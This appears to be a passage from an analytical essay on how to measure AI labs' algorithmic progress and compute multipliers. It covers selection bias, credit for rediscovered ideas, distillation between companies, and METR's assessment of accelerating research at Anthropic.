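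Scher's 16× and 60× and the direct comparison in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* all estimate catch-up progress, because they track how much less compute it takes over time to reach an old level of capability. The Rosetta Stone paper's main method, which gives 6×, is closer to measuring frontier progress because it tracks the quality of methods among the leading models of each period.

Catch-up estimates can make progress look too fast because they start from the first model known to reach a capability, which may have used compute inefficiently. Scher had no reliable compute figure for o1, so one of his lines starts from xAI's Grok 3, although o1 had probably reached the same level earlier with less compute. When he removed Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, his average fell from 57× to 44×, but the median stayed at 16×. Newer models may also do well partly because their developers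 tuned them for common tests. Reasoning models also use more computation on each answer, which the training figures leave out.

Policymakers have good reason to care about catch-up progress. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3× to 60× a year and warns that a rule based on training compute would have to keep lowering its threshold, until developers could train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. The catch-up rate helps estimate how soon others can reproduce a lab's results with little compute, but not how far the lab advanced the frontier. Dividing by 60× to measure that advance would make almost any innovation look trivial.

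Frontier progress has probably sped up since most of these studies collected their data. Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, though it couldn't determine the new rate.

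That speed-up doesn't convert directly into effective compute. Suppose compute grew 5× a year and algorithms improved 3×, for a combined 15×, while the index rose 6 points a year. If each point still took the same proportional increase in effective compute, 14 points a year would mean a combined rate of about 550×. With compute still growing 5×, algorithmic progress would be about 110× a year, more than twice the top of Ho's range. Some of the improvement must come from elsewhere, and longer reasoning when models answer is an obvious candidate. Still, using a rate measured on models from 2012 to 2023 probably overstates how many months of progress a given multiplier represents today.

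### How labs' choices bias the estimates

The most serious criticism of these estimates concerns how labs decide how much compute to use. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points to the 2024 study's assumption that all labs have equally good algorithms at any given date. In fact, the quality of algorithms differs between labs, and a lab knows something about the quality of its own before it chooses the size of a training run. A regression that can't control for this quality will attribute part of its effect to compute or data.

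Whitfill simplifies the problem by considering only the amount of training data, D. Taking logarithms, the loss L of a model is

ln L = constant − β × ln D − a × year − β × ε

β is the benefit from more data, and a is the yearly improvement from better methods. The last term contains ε, the amount by which a lab's methods are better than the trend for that year. The rate of progress in using data is a/β, because that is the yearly growth in data that would reduce the loss as much as a year of better methods does. The 2024 study in effect estimates the equation without ε.

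Suppose two labs release equally good models in the same year, and the lab with better methods uses a quarter of the data. A researcher who can't see the difference in methods would conclude that quadrupling the data achieves nothing, so their estimate of β would be far too low. Each year's improvement would then look equal to a very large increase in data, and the estimated rate of progress would be too high.

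If the lab with better methods uses four times as much data instead, its model will be much better, and the researcher will credit the whole difference to data. The estimate of β is then too high, and the estimated rate of progress, a/β, is too low. In general, the error in a/β has the opposite sign to the covariance between ln D and ε, as long as datasets grow over time, more data helps, methods improve and the covariance isn't too strongly negative. The estimate of a is also wrong, which makes the error in the ratio larger.

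Whitfill doesn't know which case is more common. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers and methods, which would make the published rates too low. But a lab that only wants to release the leading model has less need for a huge run if its methods are good. GPT-5 and Llama 4 Behemoth suggest that recent estimates may be too high, but a handful of models is too few to be sure.

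Whitfill then simulated the error using the real dataset sizes and release years from the 2024 study. He set the true rate at 45% a year and varied the correlation between data and the quality of methods, running 1,000 simulations for each value. The regression gave 16.5% a year when the correlation was 0.5 and 93% when it was −0.5. A fourfold gain in data efficiency takes 37 months at the true rate, but would take 101 months at the lower estimate and 18 months at the higher one. Whitfill warns that the size of the error depends on how much he assumed labs differ, so the direction of the error is more reliable than the numbers.

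Whitfill also gives a reason to think that the 2024 estimate could be about nine times too high. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed put β at around 0.37, but the 2024 study put it at around 0.04. If the study's a is right and its β is too low by a factor of nine, a/β is too high by the same factor. He calls this a first-pass argument. The studies differ in many other ways, and the 2024 paper attributes the gap in β to the size of the models it covers.

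This ninefold error applies to the continuous growth rate, the logarithm of the yearly factor. Progress of 3× a year has a logarithm of 1.10, and a ninth of that is 0.12, or about 1.13× a year. At that rate, the field would need more than 11 years to gain 4× from better methods alone. Ho accepts that this might be a devastating objection to his own paper. He nevertheless assumes much faster progress in his later best guess of 10×, partly because several estimation methods with different flaws point to rates of several times a year.

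*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids part of the problem, because it measures the benefit of compute within families of models that share a recipe. But all the families in its main estimate come from one company. It also compares frontier models from different labs to work out how fast methods improve, so the labs' choices can still affect that half of the calculation.

### The question behind each divisor

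A multiplier converts to a different number of months depending on the question. The table uses compute growth of 4.1× and algorithmic progress of 3×, except in the last row, which uses Scher's catch-up rates.

| Question | Divide by | Value of a 4× multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| How long would a developer that keeps the old method wait for larger runs to bring the same gain? | Compute growth | 11.8 months |
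| How long does the field take to find an equally large gain in efficiency? | Algorithmic progress | 15.1 months |
| How much sooner did the frontier reach a given capability? | Both together | 6.6 months |
| How soon could a follower reach the capability with only as much compute as the lab used? | Catch-up progress | 4.1 to 6.0 months |

The third question is the right one for a lab's effect on the pace of AI. Without the lab's innovation, the rest of the field would still have trained larger models and found other improvements, and both would have helped to close the gap. Effective compute grows by g × r a year, where g is compute growth and r is algorithmic progress, so the formula becomes

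months = 12 × ln(M) / (ln(g) + ln(r))

*From AGI to ASI* puts this combined growth at about 10× a year, which it calls conservative. At that rate, a 4× multiplier equals 7.2 months of growth.

Earlier figures are much smaller on this basis. The regression that compared Anthropic with small developers gave Anthropic a multiplier of 8.7×, which equals 18 months of compute growth at 4.1× a year. The same multiplier equals 16 months at 5× a year, and fewer than ten months if algorithms also improve 3× a year.

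The next table shows how the value of a 4× multiplier changes with the estimate of algorithmic progress, in months.

| Algorithmic progress a year | Algorithms alone | With compute growth of 4.1× | With compute growth of 5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 24.0 | 7.9 | 7.2 |
| 3× | 15.1 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| 4× | 12.0 | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| 6× | 9.3 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| 10× | 7.2 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| 20× | 5.6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 50× | 4.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 |

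Across Ho's 80% interval, the value changes almost sixfold if we divide by algorithmic progress alone, but only about 2.5-fold if we also include compute growth. Even the ninefold correction that Whitfill suggests for the 3× estimate would raise the combined figure only from 6.6 months to 10.9, because compute would still be growing. For this question, the uncertainty about algorithmic progress makes the answer less precise but not meaningless.

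### Uncertain progress and a lab's share

The uncertainty has a different effect when the lab's multiplier is calculated as a share of the field's progress. In the earlier example, a lab had a hypothetical 15% share over three years, so its multiplier was M = r^(0.15 × 3). A higher r therefore increases both the multiplier and the divisor. Compute growth is again 4.1× a year.

| Algorithmic progress a year | Lab's multiplier | Months of compute growth | Months of algorithmic progress | Months of both together |
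|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.4× | 2.7 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| 3× | 1.6× | 4.2 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 6× | 2.2× | 6.9 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| 10× | 2.8× | 8.8 | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| 20× | 3.9× | 11.5 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| 50× | 5.8× | 15.0 | 5.4 | 4.0 |

The fourth column is always 5.4 months, because 15% of three years' algorithmic progress is 15% of 36 months, however fast that progress was. The combined figure can never exceed that. Converting the lab's share into months of compute growth could give anything from under three months to 15, but the lab's effect on when AI reaches a given capability stays between about two and four months. Since the months are proportional to the share, improving the estimate of r eventually helps less here than improving the estimate of the share.

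The combined column slightly understates the delay from removing the lab. The field's growth rate r includes the lab's own work, and without that work the other labs would progress at r^0.85 a year. With r = 3, correcting for this raises the delay from 2.4 months to 2.5. The correction would matter more for a lab with a large share.

### Data that would narrow the range

The most useful missing number is probably the compute that developers spend on post-training. Epoch AI considers the public data too limited to establish a trend in post-training efficiency, although recent gains have depended heavily on post-training. Labs already have these compute figures for their own models and could publish them without describing any methods. They would need to say whether the totals include the compute used to generate synthetic training data.

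More model families with a shared recipe would help to determine k. The estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* varies from 4× to 20× depending on its value. A lab that trained three or four sizes of model with last year's methods and the same sizes with this year's would learn how much compute helps and how much the newer methods help. The larger the models, the less the lab would have to extrapolate to the frontier. Ho similarly calls for larger-scale experiments that add or remove one innovation at a time.

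Such experiments would also answer Whitfill's objection, because the researcher, not the lab, would choose the amount of compute. For data from released models, he suggests finding something that changes how much compute labs use without affecting the quality of their algorithms. A late delivery of chips might qualify, provided the lab didn't use the delay to improve its methods.

This data would also help forecast whether AI research could keep accelerating on a fixed amount of computing hardware. In Tadepalli's model of that question, knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. The model uses the efficiency of running AI systems, so the data would need to cover compute per answer as well as training.

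## Who gets credit for shared, copied and rediscovered ideas

Testing a lab's new method can show that it halves the compute needed for a given result, but not how much later that saving would have come if the lab had never existed. Another lab may have been weeks away from the same idea, or already using it in secret. A lab's effect on the pace of AI therefore depends on what everyone else would have done.

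### Three rules of credit

In this example with invented numbers, Lab A finds a method with a compute multiplier of 2, and Lab B later finds a different method that is also worth 2× on its own. The two methods partly fix the same weakness, so a model that uses both gains 3× rather than 4×. There are at least three ways to calculate A's credit. The months below are months of compute growth at 4.1× a year.

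| Rule | A's credit | Months | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First discovery | 2× | 5.9 | How much did A's method improve on what existed when it arrived? |
| Shapley share | 1.73× | 4.7 | How can A and B divide the total fairly if the order was an accident? |
| Removal | 3 / 2 = 1.5× | 3.4 | How much less efficient would today's models be without A's method? |

Credit for first discovery works much like a patent. A was first, so it gets 2×, and B gets only the 1.5× that it added. If B had been first, the labs would swap credits for the same work. The Shapley value averages over both orders, on a logarithmic scale here, and gives each lab √(2 × 1.5), or 1.73×. These shares multiply to the full 3×. Under the removal rule, each lab gets 1.5×, so the shares multiply to only 2.25×. The rule credits the rest of the gain to neither lab, because either could have supplied it alone.

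Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, faced the same problem when they divided progress in image classification among compute, data and algorithms, and they also used Shapley values. This removed one arbitrary choice, but the split still depended on which models they compared. Algorithms accounted for 71% of the improvement from AlexNet to the later model ResNeXt-101, but only 25% of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to its successor BiT-L.

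The removal rule is the right one for a question about the pace of AI, but it doesn't always give the smallest number. If A's and B's methods strengthened each other and gave 5× together, A's removal credit would be 2.5×, more than it gets for discovering its method first. If both labs had instead independently found the same 2× method, removing either one wouldn't reduce the gain. Each would then get 1×, or zero months, while the Shapley value would give each 1.41×, or about three months. This is the simplest case of "someone else would have done it", which can be true of each lab separately even though the whole gain came from the labs together.

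### When a rival would have found it anyway

The removal rule compares today's models with and without A's method, but it still does not account for the chance that somebody would have replaced the method by now. The rediscovery lag, τ, is the number of months until another developer would have found the method independently.

Suppose a lab at the frontier introduces a method with months-equivalent m at time zero, and consider a capability that the frontier reaches t months later. Without the lab, the capability could have arrived in two ways. Ordinary growth would have delivered it m months late, at time t + m. Or the rival's discovery would have delivered it at time τ, because from then on the field would have had the same method and, if t is less than τ, at least as much compute. Whichever came first would have decided the date, so

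months gained = the smaller of m and τ − t, while t is less than τ

and zero afterwards. No capability arrives earlier by more than the smaller of m and τ, and the advance shrinks to nothing as τ runs out.

With τ = 4 and compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the months gained are as follows.

| Months since the lab introduced the method | 1.2× method (m = 1.6) | 2× method (m = 5.9) | 10× method (m = 19.6) |
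|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 2× and the 10× method bring dates forward by the same amount. The 10× method gives the lab a far better model during those four months, but the field would have caught up at the same time with either method. If algorithms also improve 3× a year, the 2× method is initially worth only 3.3 months, and the rest of its column stays the same. For large innovations with fast followers, an error in τ therefore matters much more than an error in the multiplier.

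The bound also applies to a lab's whole list of innovations. If rivals would have found each one within four months, then at any date the field without the lab would have had every method it actually had four months earlier, and more compute than it had then. The lab would therefore have brought the frontier forward by at most four months, even if its itemised list were worth 64×, which converts to 35 months of compute growth.

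If a rival finds a worse version of the method, one that gives 1.5× where the lab's gives 2×, a factor of 1.33×, worth 2.4 months, remains after τ until somebody finds the rest. If the lab trails the frontier by three months and keeps its 5.9-month method secret, it moves the frontier by at most 2.9 months, because the first three months of the gain only close the gap.

### Gains that outlast rediscovery

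The bound assumes that a method only reduces the compute needed to train models. But a better model may also help its developer find the next method. Suppose the method makes the lab's own research 25% faster. In the four months before a rival catches up, the lab does five months of research, so when the rival has the method, the lab still has a month of extra results. If those results speed up research again, the lead can grow instead of fading. This exception has become more important as labs use their own models for research. According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as last year. That alone doesn't show that gains are compounding, since hiring more people and buying more chips also speeds up development.

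A discovery can also attract money and talent to the whole field. If one lab's success persuaded investors to raise compute growth from 4.1× to 5× for one year, training compute would end the year 22% higher. That gain equals 1.7 months of growth at the 4.1× rate, and it would remain even if a rival rediscovered the idea. But a lab can also draw resources away from its competitors. If Anthropic had never existed, many of its researchers would probably have worked for another lab, and its competitors could have bought some of the chips it now uses. Only the money and people that would otherwise have stayed out of AI count as an addition.

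### How fast methods spread

Nobody can observe τ directly, because once a lab releases a product, its rivals know that the idea works. The usual substitute is the time rivals took to catch up. OpenAI released the first version of its reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, which came close to it, about four months later, in January 2025.

The four months between OpenAI's reasoning model and DeepSeek's R1 are closer to a minimum for how long DeepSeek would have needed to rediscover the idea than to an estimate of it. DeepSeek knew that reasoning training was worth the effort, and it may have learned from OpenAI's models. Without that help, it might have needed much longer. But DeepSeek may not have been the relevant rival, since Google or Anthropic might have got there sooner. Release dates are also a poor guide to when each lab had the idea. People who cite R1 as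 proof that OpenAI's work made little difference are using how quickly DeepSeek followed OpenAI to estimate what would have happened without OpenAI's work.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of what happens when AI developers slow down, separates a follower's own research from diffusion, which closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap with the leader each month. The follower starts six months behind. If diffusion alone closed 10% of the gap a month, an arbitrary figure, about half would remain after seven months. Without a leader, there is no diffusion and the follower has only its own research. The observed six-month lag is therefore compatible with the follower needing much longer to rediscover the same advances alone.

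Ideas spread between labs most easily through publication. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, traced 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. Some took years to find a use, but others spread quickly. Meta's July 2024 report on Llama 3 cites a way of finishing training on high-quality data that academics had published two months earlier. Researchers at Meta published multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once, in April 2024, and DeepSeek had adapted it for DeepSeek-V3 by December.

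In Barnett's data, about half of the innovations took no more compute to develop than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100 chips. Hundreds of groups could have run those experiments, so a short lag before independent rediscovery is plausible. But the totals cover only the experiments that researchers reported, and leave out failed attempts. Among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the amount needed has also grown 2.5-fold a year. Fewer groups have the compute to discover the newest ideas, so lags may be getting longer.

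Researchers also take methods with them when they change jobs. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points to high turnover among AI researchers and notes that trade secret law doesn't cover an employee's general knowledge and skill. Departing researchers can't take the code, but they can remember which of many experiments was worth running.

Secrecy slows the spread of ideas between labs. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) assumes for simplicity that every developer benefits from better algorithms and data, but acknowledges that a frontier company may keep some gains to itself, either because it hides them or because they only work with its own models and chips. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026), a general model of how frontiers advance, predicts that openness speeds up small improvements, because more people can build on the best existing solution. When the leader hides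 its solution, others have to beat it without seeing it. A secretive lab therefore helps its rivals less, but its own methods stay ahead of theirs for longer.

### Copying through a model's outputs

Distillation lets a follower benefit from a method without learning what it was. People who measure the follower's efficiency usually count only the compute for its own training run, so they mistake the contribution of the teacher's compute and methods for the follower's skill.

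DistilBERT's multiplier of more than 30, mentioned earlier, rests on a misquoted figure. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) describes shrinking a language model called BERT from 110 million parameters to 66 million, which lowered its score on a set of language tests only from 79.5 to 77.0. Training the smaller model took eight chips about 90 hours, or 720 chip-hours. The paper compares this with RoBERTa, a different model, which took 1,024 chips for a day, or about 24,600 chip-hours, so DistilBERT used about 3% as many. Epoch AI gives this 3% as DistilBERT's compute relative to the model it was trained to imitate, but that model was BERT, whose training compute the paper doesn't report. The multiplier therefore uses BERT's score and RoBERTa's compute as its baseline.

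Even a correct ratio would leave out the teacher's compute, and DistilBERT depended heavily on its teacher, BERT. It started with half of BERT's trained layers. Starting from random values instead lowered its score by 3.7 points, more than removing the training signal from BERT's predictions did.

The same thing now happens between competitors on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), names six Chinese companies. It describes distillation as the core of their development strategy and concludes that it significantly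 shortened their timelines. The advisory also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because that figure leaves out the value of the data taken from other models.

The advisory is weaker evidence about R1 than it first appears. Its list of American models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3 omits o1 and includes several released after R1, such as Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, which could have helped only with later versions. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic quantified how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. Epoch AI mentions researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that distillation explains only part of the catch-up.

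*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) describes an Anthropic test of how much copiers gain from seeing a model's full reasoning instead of summaries. A model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. The difference doesn't measure the total gain from distillation. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new defences had cut the amount of data distillers collect by roughly 90–99%. If that lasts, followers may take longer to catch up, and Anthropic's measured advantage over them could grow without any improvement in its own methods.

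Distillation therefore makes Anthropic look less efficient compared with any rival that trained on Claude. Anthropic says frontier labs routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones, so the opposite error is also possible.

### Bought and synthetic data

Data raises a similar problem, because a lab can buy it. Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), argues that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress in recent years came from better data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same design and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to a larger training set that is much closer to the tasks people test. He makes exceptions for reasoning training and a few smaller changes, such as the Muon optimizer, and he says he is arguing from experience rather than detailed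 evidence.

Much of this data comes from outside the labs. Millidge estimates that two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI developers. The suppliers pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write problems with worked solutions. Labs also train models in replicas of popular websites and computer systems.

Suppose two labs buy the same collection of worked medical problems, and both models improve as much as if they had 1.5 times the compute. Each lab's multiplier rises by a factor of 1.5. Removing either lab would change nothing, because the other would still have the data, and much of the credit belongs to the supplier. The rediscovery lag for bought data is roughly the time it takes to sign a contract and receive the data, unless the first customer gets exclusive rights. The multiplier also leaves out the price of the data, so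 a lab that spends heavily on experts to save compute looks more efficient than one that spends the same amount on chips.

Millidge suggested training old and new designs on old and new data with fixed compute, to see where the gains come from. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* ran that experiment and found a larger gain from data than from model recipes, which supports him at small scale. But it used public collections, most of them different selections from the same web crawl, and didn't test expert-written or synthetic data, where credit is hardest to assign. Most of the measured gain came from better selection of text that every lab could already download, and selecting text better looks more like an ordinary idea that a rival could rediscover.

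### The argument over Anthropic

Some of the strongest claims about Anthropic concern work its founders did before starting the company. At OpenAI, Amodei and several colleagues who later joined him at Anthropic helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3 and wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws. Critics argue that this work set off the race to build larger language models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any comparable earlier model. The critics say Google held back from spending on that scale until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Some think that without this work, the field would have taken at least a few more years to produce something similar.

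Google's hesitation is evidence against the usual reply that somebody else would soon have scaled up anyway, although we can't tell from it how long the hesitation would have lasted. A compute multiplier is the wrong measure for this dispute because the founders' alleged contribution was to persuade people to spend more on training, which raises compute and not efficiency. The scaling paper even recommended a split between network size and text that the Chinchilla work later showed was wasteful, so its multiplier might be below 1 even though its effect on the industry was enormous. The work also belongs to OpenAI if credit is assigned by company, but to Anthropic's founders if it is assigned by person.

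Critics of Anthropic today mostly object to the pressure it puts on its rivals. Shaya Zarkesh, who worked there from October 2024 until 2026 and came to lead its internal research infrastructure team, published an open letter on December 1. He argues that Anthropic sped up the race because it believes it must stay ahead of labs that it considers less careful (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*). *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to take this seriously, because in its model each additional lab strengthens the others' incentive to race. However, if each lab adds a fixed amount of danger, labs may devote a smaller share of their compute to research as their number grows. The model is also calibrated on an assumed level of racing, so it can't be used to estimate how many months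 Anthropic's presence has added or removed.

This pressure works through rivals' decisions rather than through any method, so the rediscovery bound does not apply to it. The pressure could matter even if Anthropic had never invented anything.

Anthropic's defenders answer that the company reveals little about its research. For example, it said almost nothing in public about reasoning models until OpenAI and DeepSeek had released theirs. That is a fair reply to the charge that its papers help competitors, but Anthropic's own complaints about distillation weaken it. If Chinese labs keep pace partly by training on Claude's outputs, Claude speeds them up however little Anthropic publishes. The effect on the frontier is probably smaller, because those labs are mostly reaching capabilities that already exist.

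Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues instead that many organisations can build powerful AI, so it matters a great deal how they build it. If he is right about the number of capable rivals, removing Anthropic would delay the frontier only slightly. That would also limit how long Anthropic could stop to work on safety. Leaving aside indirect effects, removing the leading lab delays the frontier by the length of its lead over the runner-up. If that lead is only a few weeks, the lab could stop for only a few weeks before falling behind.

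CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that Anthropic will lead by less than a month. CA23 thinks Anthropic plans to race ahead and then use its lead to do safety research. CA23 also grants that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices, a benefit not measured by the length of its lead. If the prediction is right, Anthropic's direct effect on the frontier will be small, and the argument that it speeds up AI will depend almost entirely on money, competitive pressure and help to followers.

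### What a lab's share could rest on

An outside estimate still needs a value for s, the lab's share of the field's progress. A true Shapley share would require testing models with every combination of labs' methods. For ten labs that means 1,024 combinations, so any practical estimate has to use a substitute.

Staff numbers are the easiest to find, but counting staff gives an engineer who serves customers the same weight as a researcher who invents an optimizer. It also doesn't show where those people would have worked otherwise. Research compute is probably a better measure, because labs need experiments to find out which ideas work. But labs rarely publish the figure, and doubling a lab's experiments is unlikely to double its discoveries. Over three years in which compute grew 4.1× a year and algorithms improved 3× a year, a lab with 10% of the field's researchers and 20% of its research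 compute would have brought the frontier forward by 1.6 months based on its share of researchers, or 3.2 months based on its share of compute.

Papers may be the worst basis for crediting a closed lab, even though they look more objective. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett found in DeepSeek-V3, or 29%. He warns that developers tend to cite their own work, so even that share is probably too high. Across all 36 innovations, DeepSeek's share is 14% and Anthropic's is zero. The list covers only what two open developers reported using in pretraining, so it would miss anything Anthropic kept secret or did after pretraining. It also gives the transformer the same weight as DeepSeek's test of an existing technique for filling in missing text.

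All three substitutes measure how much a lab put in or published, and none includes the rediscovery lag. Dated internal records would be more useful. If two labs had found the same method without contact, the time between their first successful experiments would be a direct observation of τ. An auditor with access to both labs' records could report that gap without revealing the method.

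## What evidence from inside Anthropic adds

Anthropic knows things about its models that outsiders have to guess, such as how much compute each one took to train and how good its unreleased models are. In 2026 it let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examine some of this data. METR published its findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, and how much of any speed-up came from AI. A change in the pace of progress limits what the compute multiplier can be, though METR didn't set out to calculate one.

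### Eleven weeks of access

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the team neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

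The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a guide to the method, explains that the index jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability, so models tested on different benchmarks can be placed on one scale. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect these benchmarks to Epoch AI's public data, so a point of AECI isn't directly comparable to a point of the public index.

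METR estimates that AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but Bot Mutiny reports that a figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise the team.

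Including Anthropic's unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR dated each one by when most Anthropic employees could use it, which put it on the same timeline as the public models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the internal models don't fit the view that capability jumped once, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and otherwise rose at the old rate. With public models alone, one could argue for that view.

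The restriction to well-specified tasks matters because developers can most easily train a model on these tasks by rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI saw a similar pattern in public data, where the three measures on which it found acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Progress followed a straight line on the fourth, WeirdML V2, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for that test, so it could have missed a change. A further problem with Anthropic's internal benchmarks is that its models increasingly score near the top of them.

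### One release in months

Claude Mythos Preview shows how much, and how little, a single AECI score can reveal. The figures come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the technical document that accompanied the model. Anthropic fitted a straight line to eight of its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and found a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview stood 5.8 points above that line. Its lead over the trend was therefore

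12 × 5.8 / 13.6 = 5.1 months

These are months of Anthropic's own earlier progress, which came from both compute and methods. An earlier fit by Anthropic gave a slope of 15.5 points a year. At that rate, the same gap would equal 4.5 months.

The 5.1-month gap is easier to interpret as effective compute. If compute ordinarily grows 4.1× a year and algorithms improve 3×, effective compute grows about 2.9× in 5.1 months. If algorithms improve 10×, it grows about 4.9×. A developer could get the same gain from better methods with a multiplier of 2.9× to 4.9×, or by keeping its old methods and training the model with 2.9 to 4.9 times the compute the trend predicted. In the second case, the methods' multiplier would be 1×, and the extra compute would account for the whole gap.

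Nobody outside Anthropic can rule out the second case. According to leaked information, Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier of models, larger than the Opus models. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed from Anthropic's total supply of chips that training took about 10^27 FLOP, which would be roughly normal for the largest runs in the field. It would also be 10 to 90 times the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about 13 months earlier, whereas ordinary growth over that period would have been about fivefold. Sonnet was never Anthropic's largest tier and both compute figures are rough, so the comparison shows only that a large enough jump in compute is plausible.

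Anthropic gave a different explanation in the system card for Mythos Preview. It said the gains it could identify came from human research rather than AI assistance, and that it had interviewed the people involved to check. It withheld the details as too sensitive. Both explanations could be true, since the research may have made a bigger training run work.

Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above the old line. That is less than a month of progress and within the error bars. If Anthropic had found a generally better way to train models, Opus 4.7 would probably have benefited too, unless its training was already too far along. Its ordinary score is therefore weak evidence that size explains Mythos Preview's result. There is also no sign in the score that researchers were already producing better models with Mythos Preview's help, but nine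 days, plus whatever time staff had the model before its announcement, may have been too short for that.

A ratio of slopes that depends on one new model is even less reliable than a gap in points. Anthropic's method fits two straight lines that meet at a chosen model and divides the later slope by the earlier one. With the break at Opus 4.5, the ratio was 1.86. Moving the break one model later, to Opus 4.6, raised the ratio to 4.28, because the second line was then fitted to little data besides Mythos Preview.

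METR had more models to work with by October, but the same ambiguity affects its estimate. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a one-off jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fitted quite well. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to use the new model, raised the ratio to 1.69. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. dprkay notes that this may apply only to the slope, so extra compute could still have caused the jump. For example, Anthropic could have trained Mythos Preview with as much compute as its trend predicted and Opus 4.7 with much less.

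### From faster capability to faster multipliers

If training compute didn't grow faster than before, better methods must have supplied the extra progress, and their rate of improvement must have risen by a larger factor than the overall rate of progress did. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that compute multipliers would have to grow about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall rate to double. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

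Let c be the yearly growth of training compute and s the yearly growth of multipliers, both as natural logarithms. Ordinary progress in effective compute is c + s. If the total doubles while c stays the same, the new rate s′ has to satisfy

c + s′ = 2(c + s), so s′ / s = 2 + c/s

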